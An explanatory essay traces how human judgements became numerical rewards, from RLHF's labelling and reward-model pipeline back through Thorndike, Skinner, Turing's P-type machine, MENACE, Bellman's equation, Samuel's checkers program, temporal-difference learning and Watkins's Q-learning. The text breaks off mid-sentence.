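# How human judgements came to be converted into numerical reward signals for learning systems

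## What does it mean to turn a human judgement into a reward?

Developers train chat assistants and many other AI systems partly on numbers that stand for what people judged better or worse. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect judgements, usually choices between two answers the system has written. They fit a model to these judgements that gives any answer a single number, the reward, and then adjust the system so that its answers score higher. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT, the assistant OpenAI released in 2022. It is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text. RLHF grew out of two lines of research that long had little to do with each other, one on training by reward and one on measuring what people prefer.

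### From a choice to a changed model

In February 2025, the researcher Nathan Lambert asked two chat assistants for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and he prints both results in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026). One describes, in rhyming couplets, a fish that chases the sunlight. The other plays on the three-second memory that people ascribe to goldfish. The question of which poem is better has no right answer, unlike the question of who is president of the United States. Suppose a labeller, someone paid to compare answers, reads both poems and picks the second. In the usual procedure, five steps lead from that choice to a changed model.

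1. Judgement. The labeller finds the second poem better, perhaps for a clear reason, perhaps on a feeling. The developer has normally supplied detailed instructions about what should count.
2. Recorded label. The labeller presses a button. Some screens offer five grades, from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle; Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, used eight grades and no tie in 2022. Even so, Anthropic and others reduced the grade to a binary record for training, with one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected".
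3. Fitted score. From a large pile of such records, by many labellers, developers train a separate neural network, the reward model, to give chosen answers higher numbers than rejected ones. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores.
4. Reward. The language model writes a new answer to some prompt, and the reward model returns one number for it. No person need read this answer.
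5. Changed policy. A training algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that the wording of high-scoring answers becomes more probable, and the cycle starts again with fresh answers.

Turning a judgement into a reward discards first the labeller's reasons, then the strength of the preference. The preference that remains is relative. As Lambert points out, "chosen" means only better than the alternative on the screen, and both answers may be wrong. The reward used to adjust the model is usually for a text that no labeller has seen, and it estimates how people like those who made the comparisons would judge that text. Strictly speaking, then, the judgement on the goldfish poem becomes a training example for a system that produces rewards, rather than a reward itself.

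According to Lambert, labellers judge poems rather than write good ones for the model to copy because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

### Agents, rewards and returns

The last two steps belong to reinforcement learning. The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines it as learning how to map situations to actions so as to maximise a numerical reward signal. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a refinery controller. Calling it an agent doesn't imply that it has a mind. The environment is everything the agent acts on.

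Lambert explains the remaining terms with a thermostat that learns from scratch to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the information the agent acts on, here the room's temperature. The actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The reward is a single number given after each action, 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 if not. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the state, and it may be probabilistic. At the start the policy is practically random, so the heater switches on and off regardless of the temperature, and the temperature swings. Over many rounds the policy shifts towards heating when the room is cold, because that brings more reward.

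More reward over what period, though? Turning on the heater in a very cold room earns nothing at first. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of all later rewards, in which the more distant ones usually count for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $G_t$ is the return from time $t$ onwards, each $R$ is the reward at one later step, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the heater needs three steps to bring a cold room into the target band, and the room then stays there. With $\gamma$ at 0, only the next reward counts, so heating and not heating both give a return of 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer either. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, heating yields 0.81 for the third step, 0.729 for the fourth and so on, which adds up to 8.1, while leaving the heater off still yields 0. A value function estimates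 the return to expect from a given state, so a cold room with a working heater has a high value even though its reward is low.

Language models fit this scheme only after some trimming, as a comparison based on Lambert's account makes plain.

| | Thermostat | Language model in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| State | Room temperature | The prompt |
| Action | Heater on or off | A whole answer |
| Reward | 1 near the target, otherwise 0 | The reward model's number for the answer |
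| What follows | The room warms or cools | Another prompt from a prepared set, whatever the answer was |
| Return | Discounted sum over many steps | Usually that one number, with no discount |
| Policy at the start | Random | A model that already writes fluent text |

Researchers call a one-step task of this kind a bandit problem, after the slot machine. Developers can treat a long conversation as many steps, but the usual set-up has none of the delayed consequences that made the thermostat's problem interesting. RLHF therefore applies reinforcement learning's algorithms to a task that is much simpler in this respect, and the difficulty lies in the reward instead.

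### Evaluation instead of correction

A reward is a different kind of feedback from that used in supervised learning, the more common form of machine learning, where each training example comes with the correct response. If the correct output is 10 and the learner produces 12, the error is +2, so the learner can correct its output by lowering it by 2. If the learner instead receives a reward of 12, it can't determine from that number alone what to change or whether 12 is a good score.

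In *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, Andrew Barto imagines a website that scores each film by the percentage of its professional reviews that were positive. The critics may have written about what the film lacked and how to fix it, but the percentage leaves all of that out. A filmmaker who wants higher scores has to make different films and see how they do. Barto prefers to call this "trial-and-evaluation" rather than the usual "trial and error", because there is no error in the supervised-learning sense to work from. The advantage is that whoever or whatever supplies the score does not need to know what the ideal film would look like.

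A system that learns from rewards has to explore, which means trying actions other than the one with the best record so far. Sutton and Barto tested the effect of exploration on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten actions of unknown average reward and 1,000 choices to make. A method that always took the action with the best record earned about 1 per choice, where the best possible was about 1.55, and it found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, an unlucky first sample of the best action led the method to abandon it permanently. A method that picked at random one time in ten did better in the long run, although it kept using some of its choices on actions whose records already suggested they were inferior.

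A score that doesn't specify how to reach the goal must at least specify the right goal. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning. If the designer also rewards capturing pieces, the program may find ways to capture pieces while losing the game.

RLHF uses both kinds of feedback. The reward model learns by supervision, with the labeller's choice as the correct response. Only the language model learns from evaluation, when it trains on the reward model's scores. The labeller of the goldfish poems is in the position of Barto's critics: a note about the third line would help a poet, but the standard procedure has no way to record it.

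### Costs, rewards and preferences

So far, "reward" has covered both a thermostat's temperature check and a reader's taste in verse. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue that using the word so broadly hides a problem, because it now refers to three different things.

The idea of a cost comes from control engineering. A cost measures something physical, such as the energy a machine consumes over a run, and engineers can often work out the best achievable figure. A reward is a number that a learning system is trained to maximise, an idea researchers took from the study of animal behaviour. A preference is a person's attitude to one thing compared with another, and it may shift with experience or with how a screen displays the options. Lambert says more bluntly in *Lecture 8*, a later set of teaching slides, that costs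 are given, rewards are a convenience, and preferences are "not obviously a scalar at all" (a scalar is a single number).

The first two hardly differ arithmetically, since minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative. The distinction concerns where the number comes from, and it is less clear than the slides suggest. The refinery controller in Sutton and Barto's textbook trades off yield, cost and quality at rates that somebody had to specify. Their example of a robot that collects empty cans may lose reward "when somebody yells at it". Human judgement already entered these systems through a designer who set the rule and could inspect all of it, whereas in RLHF it enters through many separate choices by people who never see the resulting rule.

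Lambert and colleagues argue that RLHF merged the study of preferences, reinforcement learning and control theory, and took over assumptions from each. The study of preferences supplied the premise that people's preferences exist and that numbers can capture all of them, and reinforcement learning the premise that a higher score means better behaviour. Control theory supplied the premise that a best solution exists, along with guarantees that hold for environments whose workings do not change. Practitioners then added assumptions that they seldom state: that choices between pairs are a suitable basis for human values, that one model can stand for many people once their choices are pooled, and that changes in what people want over time do no serious harm. Lambert later wrote that RLHF inherited the optimisers of reinforcement learning without the guarantees.

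This claim about intellectual history includes a prediction, and it needs testing. Lambert and colleagues ran no experiment, and much of their paper consists of questions for developers to answer. The most relevant figure they cite is that reward models agreed with people's judgements in roughly 60 to 75 per cent of cases across several projects between 2020 and 2022. That fits the thesis, since a single score must be wrong for somebody when people disagree, but it fits equally well with careless labelling or with pairs of answers so close that the choice was nearly random. A false premise also does not always do much damage. Three years later, Lambert describes RLHF as crucial to training a strong model, so the merger has at least been good enough for many practical purposes.

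Evidence against the thesis would show that people make the same choice when asked again in a different setting, that higher-scoring answers continue to be better as training pushes the scores up, and that one score serves people who disagree about as well as people who agree. Evidence exists on all three points, most of it more recent than the 2023 paper.

### The steps in order of date

The two lines of research took more than a century to meet. The dates here come from Lambert and colleagues, Barto, and Lambert.

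- 1911: Edward Thorndike published *Animal Intelligence*, and theories of animal learning like his later inspired the first learning machines.
- 1947: John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions under which a single numerical scale can represent a person's preferences.
- 1948: Alan Turing proposed a "pleasure-pain" system as a basis for machine intelligence, before he had a computer on which to try it.
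- 1952: Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their method for turning paired comparisons into scores.
- 1957: Richard Bellman published the equation that ties the long-run value of a situation to the values of those that can follow it.
- 1972: Harry Klopf brought trial-and-error learning back into machine learning, and from 1977 the US Air Force paid for the project that examined his ideas.
- 2017: Paul Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing programs on people's choices between recorded stretches of play.
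- 2019: Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models.
- 2020: Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used it to train models that summarise text.
- 2022: Long Ouyang and colleagues used it to make a general language model follow instructions, and ChatGPT followed the same recipe with small changes.
- 2024: The Tülu 3 project at the Allen Institute for AI coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a check, such as a known answer to a mathematics problem, takes the place of a human judgement.

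## How did reward and punishment become a way to train machines?

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in wooden boxes with food visible outside. To get out of one box, a cat had to press down a platform, claw at a string and push a bar up or down. Most of the cats scratched and bit at everything until some movement happened to work. Thorndike put each cat back many times and timed its escapes. The times almost always fell, for example from 300 seconds to 6 or 7.

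He stated the result as the Law of Effect in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). If satisfaction closely follows an animal's response to a situation, the connection between the two strengthens, and the animal is more likely to repeat the response in that situation. Discomfort weakens the connection. The stronger the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. The law describes learning that combines trying responses with remembering where they worked. Natural selection also keeps what works, but it does not tie it to a situation. In supervised learning, the learner ties responses to situations without having to try any out.

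The law describes how one satisfying event affects one connection, and it includes no quantity that the animal maximizes. A cat that follows the law does not add up its satisfactions or give up a small one now for a larger one later, so the law has no counterpart to the return.

The word "reinforcement" came from a different kind of experiment. According to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Of Mice, Men, and Machines* (2024), it was first used in connection with learning in the 1927 English translation of Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes. Pavlov's dogs began to salivate at a neutral signal, such as a bell, once food had regularly followed it. The food came whatever the dog did, so reinforcement meant strengthening a link between events, not grading behaviour. Psychologists later used the same word for experiments like Thorndike's, in which the food depended on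 what the animal did.

B. F. Skinner, who dominated the next generation of this research, explained learning without appealing to inner satisfaction. *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs* (Crair, 2025) recounts his view that psychology should study only observable, measurable behaviour and never refer to an "inner agent". In Skinner's usage, a consequence reinforces a behaviour if the behaviour then becomes more frequent. An experimenter can establish this by counting lever presses, without knowing whether the rat enjoys its food pellet. This definition made reinforcement much easier to apply to machines, since a machine can have a reinforcer in Skinner's sense without having feelings.

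Skinner's training method depended heavily on the trainer's judgement. He and his colleagues once wanted a pigeon to bowl a wooden ball by swiping at it with its beak. They waited a long time for a swipe to reward, but none came. They then decided to reward any behaviour with the slightest resemblance to a swipe, perhaps only a look at the ball, and after that to reward only closer and closer approximations. Within minutes the pigeon was bouncing the ball off the walls of the box. Skinner called this shaping. The trainers had to decide from moment to moment which movements were close enough to earn food.

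### Turing's pleasure and pain

In a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory in London, Alan Turing described a machine that a person could train by reward and punishment. As Copeland and Proudfoot (1996) explain in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, this "P-type" machine has two special inputs, one for pleasure or reward and one for pain or punishment. The machine follows a table of rules that is mostly blank at the start, and training fills in the rest.

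Copeland and Proudfoot simplify Turing's example to five states:

| State | Control symbol | External action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uncertain | A |
| 2 | 0, definite | B |
| 3 | 1, tentative | B |
| 4 | Uncertain | A |
| 5 | 1, definite | B |

The machine performs the action listed for its present state, then uses the control symbol to work out its next state. If the symbol is 0, it doubles the number of the present state, divides by five and takes the remainder. If the symbol is 1, it adds 1 to the doubled number before dividing. It doesn't matter what A and B are. Suppose the machine starts in state 2.

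1. It performs B. The symbol is 0, and twice 2 is 4, so it moves to state 4.
2. It performs A. State 4 has no symbol yet, so the machine picks one at random, say 0, and enters it as tentative. Twice 4 is 8, which leaves a remainder of 3, so it moves to state 3.
3. It performs B. The tentative symbol is 1, and twice 3 plus 1 is 7, which leaves 2. The machine is back where it started, and if nobody interferes it will repeat B, A, B indefinitely.

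The trainer can apply pleasure or pain at any moment. Pleasure makes every tentative entry in the table definite, while pain makes them all uncertain again, so the machine chooses again at random when it next uses one. If the random choice in state 4 had been 1, for instance, the machine would have stayed in state 4 and repeated A until the trainer applied pain.

Suppose the trainer likes the A in step 2 and applies pleasure at once. The 0 that the machine has just picked becomes permanent. So does the 1 in state 3, which the machine has not yet used in this run and so could not have contributed to the A. States 2, 3 and 4 are now definite, and they lead only to each other. In this example, neither pleasure nor pain can change a definite entry, so a single signal has locked the machine into its loop permanently. In a more general description of such machines, Turing allowed pain to disrupt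 even fixed features.

The trainer of Turing's 1948 machine cannot signal that one outcome was twice as good as another, and the machine keeps no tally and has nothing to maximise. In this respect it is even simpler than Thorndike's law, which had degrees of satisfaction. The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics explains Turing's pleasure and pain as "a numerical reward signal", which applies a later idea to his work.

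Working on paper, Turing trained a P-type machine with an added external memory until it became a universal machine, meaning one that can carry out any computation given the right instructions. But the method required a good deal of intelligence from the trainer, and he called it "perhaps a little disappointing" and not enough like the way one teaches a child.

The influence of Turing's P-type machine on later reinforcement learning is hard to substantiate. The report describing it appeared in an edited collection only in 1968, and Copeland and Proudfoot found that it attracted little discussion even then. Barto writes in *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning* that Turing's ideas undoubtedly influenced everything that followed in the field, but he presents the pleasure-pain system as something his group discovered during its own research.

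About half a century after Turing, Ovi Chris Rouly built working P-type machines. *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines* explains that they had no human trainer and that pleasure was a reduction in some need, such as hunger. In one experiment with 255 simulated mice, most failed to learn to survive and several were marginally successful. Three did so well that Rouly ran out of time and had to switch them off. They had learned to stay near the food and not explore. Another 255 mice with the same sense of smell but no learning mechanism all failed to survive. The scheme can evidently learn something, if rarely. But Rouly also gave the mice a library of suitable behaviours to choose from, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of Turing's own rule.

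### Dividing the credit

In "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" (1961), Marvin Minsky asked how a learning system should distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it. He called this the credit-assignment problem, and fixing every tentative entry at once is a crude answer to it. A chess player who wins after forty moves knows that the game went well, but cannot tell from the result alone which moves to repeat.

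Psychologists had already met the same difficulty. Some early critics of the Law of Effect could not see how satisfaction could act on a movement that was already over. Clark Hull, who built on Thorndike's work, suggested that each action leaves a fading trace in the animal, so food would strengthen recent actions more than earlier ones. From the data he had, Hull estimated that the traces were practically gone after 30 to 40 seconds.

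In his 1954 doctoral dissertation, Minsky described a learning machine made of analogue components called SNARCs, or Stochastic Neural-Analog Reinforcement Calculators, which he meant to resemble the modifiable connections between nerve cells. Other inventors had already built machines that learned mazes. Thomas Ross's 1933 machine stored its path in the settings of switches. Claude Shannon demonstrated a mechanical mouse called Theseus in 1952, though magnets and relays under the maze floor, rather than the mouse itself, stored the successful directions.

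Also in 1954, Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark at MIT simulated a small neural network that learned by trial and error. In *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, Barto says that he knows of no earlier case of machine learning on a digital computer and that their algorithm was based on instrumental conditioning, the psychologists' term for experiments like Thorndike's. Training adjusted the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Copeland and Proudfoot consider weights, or some equivalent, the key to finding workable training methods, because an algorithm can raise or lower them a little at a time. Small steps also limit the damage when training strengthens a connection by accident, because later trials can reverse the change. In Turing's table, an accidental entry could become permanent.

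### From the trainer to the task

*Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) described a device made of matchboxes and beads that learned to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) in small steps, by trial and error. Donald Michie, who had worked at the wartime codebreaking centre Bletchley Park, first built it by hand and later simulated its essentials on a Pegasus 2 computer. He called it MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine.

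The machine has a matchbox for each position it may have to play from, about 304 according to the University of Göttingen. Each box contains coloured beads, and each colour stands for a move. The operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random, plays that move and leaves the box open. According to *A Matchbox Game-Learning Machine* (Gardner, 1991), after a win the operator adds to each open box three beads of the colour drawn from it, and after a draw, one. After a loss, the operator removes the drawn bead from each box.

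The boxes for early moves start with more beads than the boxes for late ones: four of each colour for the first move, then three, then two, then one. The same result therefore has a different effect at different stages of the game. For a box with three possible moves, the chance of playing the same move next time changes as follows:

| Result of the game | First-move box (4 beads of each colour) | Last-move box (1 bead of each colour) |
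|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 4 in 12, or 33% | 1 in 3, or 33% |
| Win | 7 in 15, or 47% | 4 in 6, or 67% |
| Draw | 5 in 13, or 38% | 2 in 4, or 50% |
| Loss | 3 in 11, or 27% | 0 in 2, or 0% |

This is a modest answer to the credit-assignment problem. A late move is more likely to have caused a loss, so it makes sense for the late boxes to change most. But the operator rewards or punishes all the moves in a game together. A blunder that the opponent failed to exploit gets three beads along with the good moves, and only further games can correct the error. A single loss also permanently removes a move from a last-move box, because the operator adds beads only for colours drawn from it.

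MENACE's operator only has to know the rules of the game and count beads, whereas Turing's trainer had to decide whether the machine was doing well. Human judgement entered earlier, when Michie decided how much a draw was worth compared with a win. A machine given no beads for a draw would have less incentive to play for one. Gardner notes that MENACE, unlike Arthur Samuel's earlier checkers program, does not analyse its past play to devise new strategies. But its way of getting feedback has lasted. In 2017, Crair recalls, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for each win and −1 for each loss.

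In 1968 Michie and R. A. Chambers applied trial and error to a physical task. Their program BOXES had to balance a pole hinged to a cart that could move along a track. The program received a signal only when it failed, because the pole fell or the cart reached the end of the track, and nobody judged its individual movements.

Bernard Widrow and Fred Smith had used supervised learning on a version of this task four years earlier, which required a teacher who could already balance the pole. A failure signal provides much less information than such a teacher, since it comes once per attempt and the decisive mistake may happen well before the pole falls, but it doesn't require anyone to know how to do the task. For decades afterward, most researchers also took their rewards from the task, before some turned to people again.

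### Teachers and critics

Widrow worked with both kinds of feedback, and this has caused some confusion about who invented what. In 1960 he and Marcian Hoff published a rule for adjusting the weights of a simple network:

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(d - y)\,x$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the network's output, $d$ is the correct output, $\alpha$ (alpha) is a small number that sets the size of the step, and $\Delta w$ is the resulting change in the weight on that input. The method is supervised, because it requires the correct output $d$ for every training example. The formula contains no reward and nothing about the future, so some secondary histories are mistaken in crediting Widrow and Hoff with "reward-to-go", another name for the return. The mistake is understandable, because Widrow and Hoff did use the language of reward and punishment.

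In 1973, Widrow, Narendra Gupta and Sidhartha Maitra published a method that does learn from reward. They modified the 1960 rule to work without correct answers, and showed that it could learn to play blackjack from wins and losses. After a win, the method uses its own decisions in place of $d$, as though they had been correct; after a loss, it uses the opposite decisions. All the decisions in a hand are therefore rewarded or punished together, as in MENACE. Widrow and his colleagues called this "learning with a critic", as opposed to "learning with a teacher". The critic can be something other than a person, such as the result of a hand in blackjack.

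By then many researchers had lost sight of the difference between trial-and-error learning and supervised learning. Farley and Clark turned to pattern recognition within a year of their trial-and-error network. Frank Rosenblatt, who developed an early neural network called the perceptron, wrote of rewards and punishments while studying supervised systems. Engineers began using the phrase "reinforcement learning" in the 1960s, as research on real trial-and-error learning was becoming rare.

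Animal psychology may have added to the confusion by using the word "conditioning" for two kinds of experiment. In 1981 Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out that the Widrow–Hoff rule was nearly identical to a leading model of Pavlovian conditioning. The similarity makes sense if the dog is seen as predicting whether food will follow the bell, because what happens next supplies the correct answer. Thorndike's cat could tell only whether it had escaped, not which movement it should have made.

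### How much of this is behaviourism?

Crair writes that the core concept of reinforcement learning comes "directly from Skinner's school of psychology". Sutton, who studied psychology before he took up computing, told Crair that this background was his "secret weapon" and that reinforcement learning is "basically instrumental learning". In *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, Barto also derives the field's basic ideas from psychologists' theories of animal learning, but he gives more weight to influences other than Skinner, including Thorndike, Pavlovian conditioning and Harry Klopf. Klopf held that organisms seek to maximise a kind of pleasure, a concept Skinner had wanted to keep out of psychology.

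Sutton and Barto are reliable about what they read, but their algorithms resemble the theories of Thorndike and Hull more closely than Skinner's. Skinner disliked the idea of connections stored inside the animal, while a learning machine depends on something stored, whether table entries, beads or weights. Hull's fading traces have a direct counterpart in later algorithms, which keep a decaying record of recent actions so that a reward can strengthen them.

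Psychologists have also tested Thorndike's assumption, built into all these machines, that learning consists of strengthening actions that have good consequences. In an experiment Hugh Blodgett reported in 1929, one group of rats explored a maze without finding food and seemed to learn little. When food appeared, they rapidly caught up with rats that had found food there from the start, so they had evidently learned the maze without reward. Edward Tolman took results like this to show that animals form a "cognitive map" of their surroundings, which they can use later when they have a reason to.

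Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran a more pointed test in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, with the lever out of reach, they gave the rats free pellets and injected some of the rats with a drug that caused nausea, until those rats refused the pellets. When the rats got the lever back, it no longer delivered pellets, and the injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start. Pressing had never made them ill, so a rule that strengthens or weakens a response only by what followed it can't easily explain the difference. A rat that expects a pellet and no longer wants one would behave this way, though not every psychologist accepts that explanation.

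A year later, Adams found that rats that had earned 100 pellets before the nausea pressed much less afterwards, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as ever. The Law of Effect thus seems to fit well-practised habits better than learning in general. Like psychology, reinforcement learning has since come to distinguish between two kinds of learning. Some of its algorithms store what has worked, as MENACE does, and others learn a model of their surroundings and use it to plan.

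The success of these algorithms has revived interest in simple learning by association. The Stockholm biologist Johan Lind, whom Crair cites, finds it paradoxical that biologists largely dismiss such learning as too simple to explain complex behaviour in animals, while people celebrate it for producing humanlike behaviour in computers. The machines show that trial and error can lead to complex behaviour. But they can run through millions of trials, far more than Thorndike's cats needed, so their success is weak evidence that animals develop complex behaviour in the same way.

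Thorndike later revised his law, partly because reward and punishment turned out to have different effects. Research since then has found that animals handle attractive and unpleasant events through different brain mechanisms. For a machine that receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, however, reward and punishment are opposite amounts of the same quantity.

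## How did reward become a quantity to maximise over time?

Control engineers were used to weighing gains against losses on one scale. In the late 1950s they began to use the term "optimal control" for designing a controller that maximises or minimises a measure of a system's behaviour over time. They mostly calculated the best controller and did not expect it to learn. Their work stayed largely separate from research on trial-and-error learning for about thirty years.

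### Bellman's equation

A controller's best decision now depends on the decisions it will make later. The mathematician Richard Bellman dealt with this by working backwards. Once the value of every possible later situation is known, finding the best decision one step earlier takes only a comparison, and the calculation can then go back another step. He called the method dynamic programming. In 1957 he described a version for systems that involve chance, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP specifies the states a system can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state and reward after each action. The highest return that any policy can be expected to achieve from a state $s$, written $v_*(s)$, then satisfies the Bellman equation:

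$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\, v_*(s')\,\bigr]$$

For each action $a$, the sum averages the reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$ over all possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability $p$. The value of $s$ is the largest of these averages. There is one such equation for every state, and together they have a single solution if the number of states is finite and $\gamma$ is below 1. A controller that has these values needs to look only one step ahead, because the values already take later rewards into account.

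Sutton and Barto give the example of a can-collecting robot whose battery is either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for people to bring them or, when the battery is low, recharge. Suppose that searching brings in 2 cans on average and waiting brings in 1, with a reward of 1 per can. Searching on a high battery leaves it low half the time. Searching on a low battery runs it flat 40% of the time. The robot then collects nothing, receives a reward of −3 and has to be rescued and recharged. Recharging on its own earns nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9.

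In 1960 Ronald Howard published policy iteration, a method that solves such problems by alternating two calculations. It works out the value of each state under the current policy, then changes the policy wherever another action would be worth more. Starting from a robot that always waits, the method needs three rounds:

| Policy | Value, high battery | Value, low battery | Improvement found |
|---|---|---|---|
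| Always wait | 10 | 10 | Search when high (worth 11) |
| Search when high, wait when low | 11.8 | 10 | Recharge when low (worth 10.6) |
| Search when high, recharge when low | 13.8 | 12.4 | None |

The robot in this example never collected a can. Everything came from the probabilities and rewards, which somebody had to know beforehand.

According to Sutton and Barto, solving the equation directly relies on three assumptions that are rarely true in practice. The probabilities must be accurate, there must be enough computing power, and the state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future (the Markov property). Computing power runs out quickly because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them, a problem Bellman called the "curse of dimensionality".

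The equation also needs a known, fixed reward rule, which is easy to overlook because $p$ includes the rewards along with the facts about batteries and cans. An engineer can measure a battery's chance of running flat, but the penalty of 3 for a rescue is a decision about how much a rescue matters. If the penalty were 1, the best policy would be to keep searching on a low battery. Dynamic programming finds the best policy for either penalty but does not help the designer choose between them.

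### A program without a reward

While Bellman was developing dynamic programming, Arthur Samuel at IBM was teaching a computer to play checkers. He had a learning program by 1955, demonstrated it on television in 1956 and published his account in 1959. The program searched ahead through possible moves and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces on each side. It then worked back to the current position, assuming that each player would choose the move that scored best for their own side.

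Samuel's main learning method adjusted the weights after each move so that the score of an earlier position came closer to the score the program obtained by searching from a later one. A position could therefore get credit for an advantage that appeared only several moves later. Moving an estimate towards a later estimate is also the basic operation of dynamic programming, but Samuel's program did it while playing forwards through games. Andrew Barto reports finding no reference to Samuel in Bellman's publications, or to Bellman in Samuel's (*Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges*, 2019). He suspects that early AI researchers and control engineers had too little contact.

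Samuel's program had no explicit reward and received no special signal for winning. Instead, Samuel gave the feature for piece advantage a large, fixed weight and let the other weights vary. The learning method only made scores consistent with each other, and a program could achieve this by giving every position the same score. Samuel recognised that the fixed weight made this outcome less likely but could not rule it out, because the other weights could cancel it.

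During long sessions of self-play, the program sometimes got worse. Samuel got it improving again by setting its largest adjustable weight to zero. He thought this jolted the program out of a dead end in its search for better weights. Sutton and Barto suggest that the program may have drifted towards scores that agreed with each other but had little to do with winning. Even so, good amateurs found the program "tricky but beatable". A reward at the end of each game would have tied the scores to the result.

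### Klopf and the Amherst project

Harry Klopf, a US Air Force scientist, revived the idea of learning by maximising reward in a theory of the brain. Biologists commonly explained living things by homeostasis, the tendency to hold variables such as body temperature within narrow limits. Klopf considered homeostasis only a subgoal. He argued that organisms aim above all to maximise certain variables related to pleasure, and coined the word "heterostasis" for the state in which those variables are highest. He applied the idea even to single nerve cells, for which he thought excitation served as reward and inhibition as punishment.

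Mathematically, maximising reward is a more general idea than seeking equilibrium, and includes it. The learning thermostat described earlier maximises its reward by keeping the temperature steady. Rewards can also express goals with no natural stopping point, such as collecting more cans.

Richard Sutton came across Klopf's work as an undergraduate at Stanford. He recalls in Communications of the ACM's *A Rewarding Line of Work* that he had been reading everything in the library about learning and machine intelligence, and was disappointed to find mostly pattern recognition. He wrote to Klopf, who met him for lunch and suggested the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The Air Force had been funding a project there since 1977 to find out whether Klopf's theory had any merit. Barto was already working on it as a postdoctoral researcher, and the project had to deliver only reports.

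Not all of Klopf's theory held up. Barto says in *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning* that he and Sutton took from it the idea of a learner that tries to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, or that this was at least their interpretation of Klopf. Thorndike's law and Turing's machine had not included such a total to maximise.

Klopf's claim about single nerve cells remains unresolved. In 2018 Vivek Athalye and colleagues triggered dopamine-producing nerve cells in mice whenever a monitored group of other nerve cells produced a chosen pattern of activity, and the pattern became more frequent. Barto considers this encouraging for Klopf's claim, but notes that learning inside individual cells is not the only possible explanation.

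### Learning from changes in a prediction

A learner that maximises a sum over time still has to work out which actions contributed to it. Sutton drew on animal psychology for a way to do this. A signal that regularly comes before food can become rewarding in itself (a "secondary reinforcer"). Likewise, a program's own prediction of future reward can supply feedback before the reward arrives. If a chess program's estimate of its chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 per cent after a move, the program can treat the 10-point rise as an immediate reward.

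This is temporal-difference learning. After each step, the program calculates

$$\delta = R + \gamma V(S') - V(S)$$

where $V(S)$ is its estimate for the state it has left, $R$ is the reward it has just received, and $V(S')$ is its estimate for the state it has reached. The program then moves $V(S)$ a fraction of the way towards the new figure. A positive $\delta$ (delta) means that things are going better than it had predicted.

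In 1983, Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson applied the idea to a physical task, the pole-balancing problem from Michie and Chambers's BOXES, with failure as the only signal. In their program, a critic learned to predict failure and an actor learned which way to push the cart. If a push increased the critic's prediction of failure, the program penalised the actor for it while the pole was still up.

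In 1988 Sutton published temporal-difference learning as a general method of prediction, separate from any task of choosing actions, and proved some of its mathematical properties. Samuel had used an early version of the method, and Barto and Sutton discovered in 1981 that Ian Witten had published a rule of this kind in 1977. In the 1990s neuroscientists pointed out that the method resembles the behaviour of dopamine-producing neurons, which respond strongly to a reward only when the animal did not expect it, much as $\delta$ is large only when the prediction was wrong. Barto and Sutton had not known about this behaviour when they developed their algorithms.

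### How Watkins joined the lines

Chris Watkins had tried and failed to write a doctorate on how children's intelligence develops, and had left Cambridge for a job at Philips Research Labs. In 1987 the company sent him to a machine learning workshop in California. Bored during one talk, he interrupted to ask whether the speaker had done any work on animal learning. The speaker answered that it had "all been done". Watkins recalls in *Reinforcement Learning: some history* that Sutton liked the question and gave him some of his papers in the coffee break.

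Watkins read the 1983 pole-balancing paper repeatedly on the flight home. The algorithm seemed unrelated to any other theory, and he felt there had to be a framework that explained why it worked. He found one in the Philips library, in a 1962 book on dynamic programming by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus. They assumed that the whole MDP was known. Watkins wondered whether an animal or agent inside an MDP could still learn the best policy if it did not know the MDP's structure and met only one state at a time, and how much it would have to remember.

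His simplest answer was Q-learning. The agent keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, an estimate of the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it updates one of these numbers:

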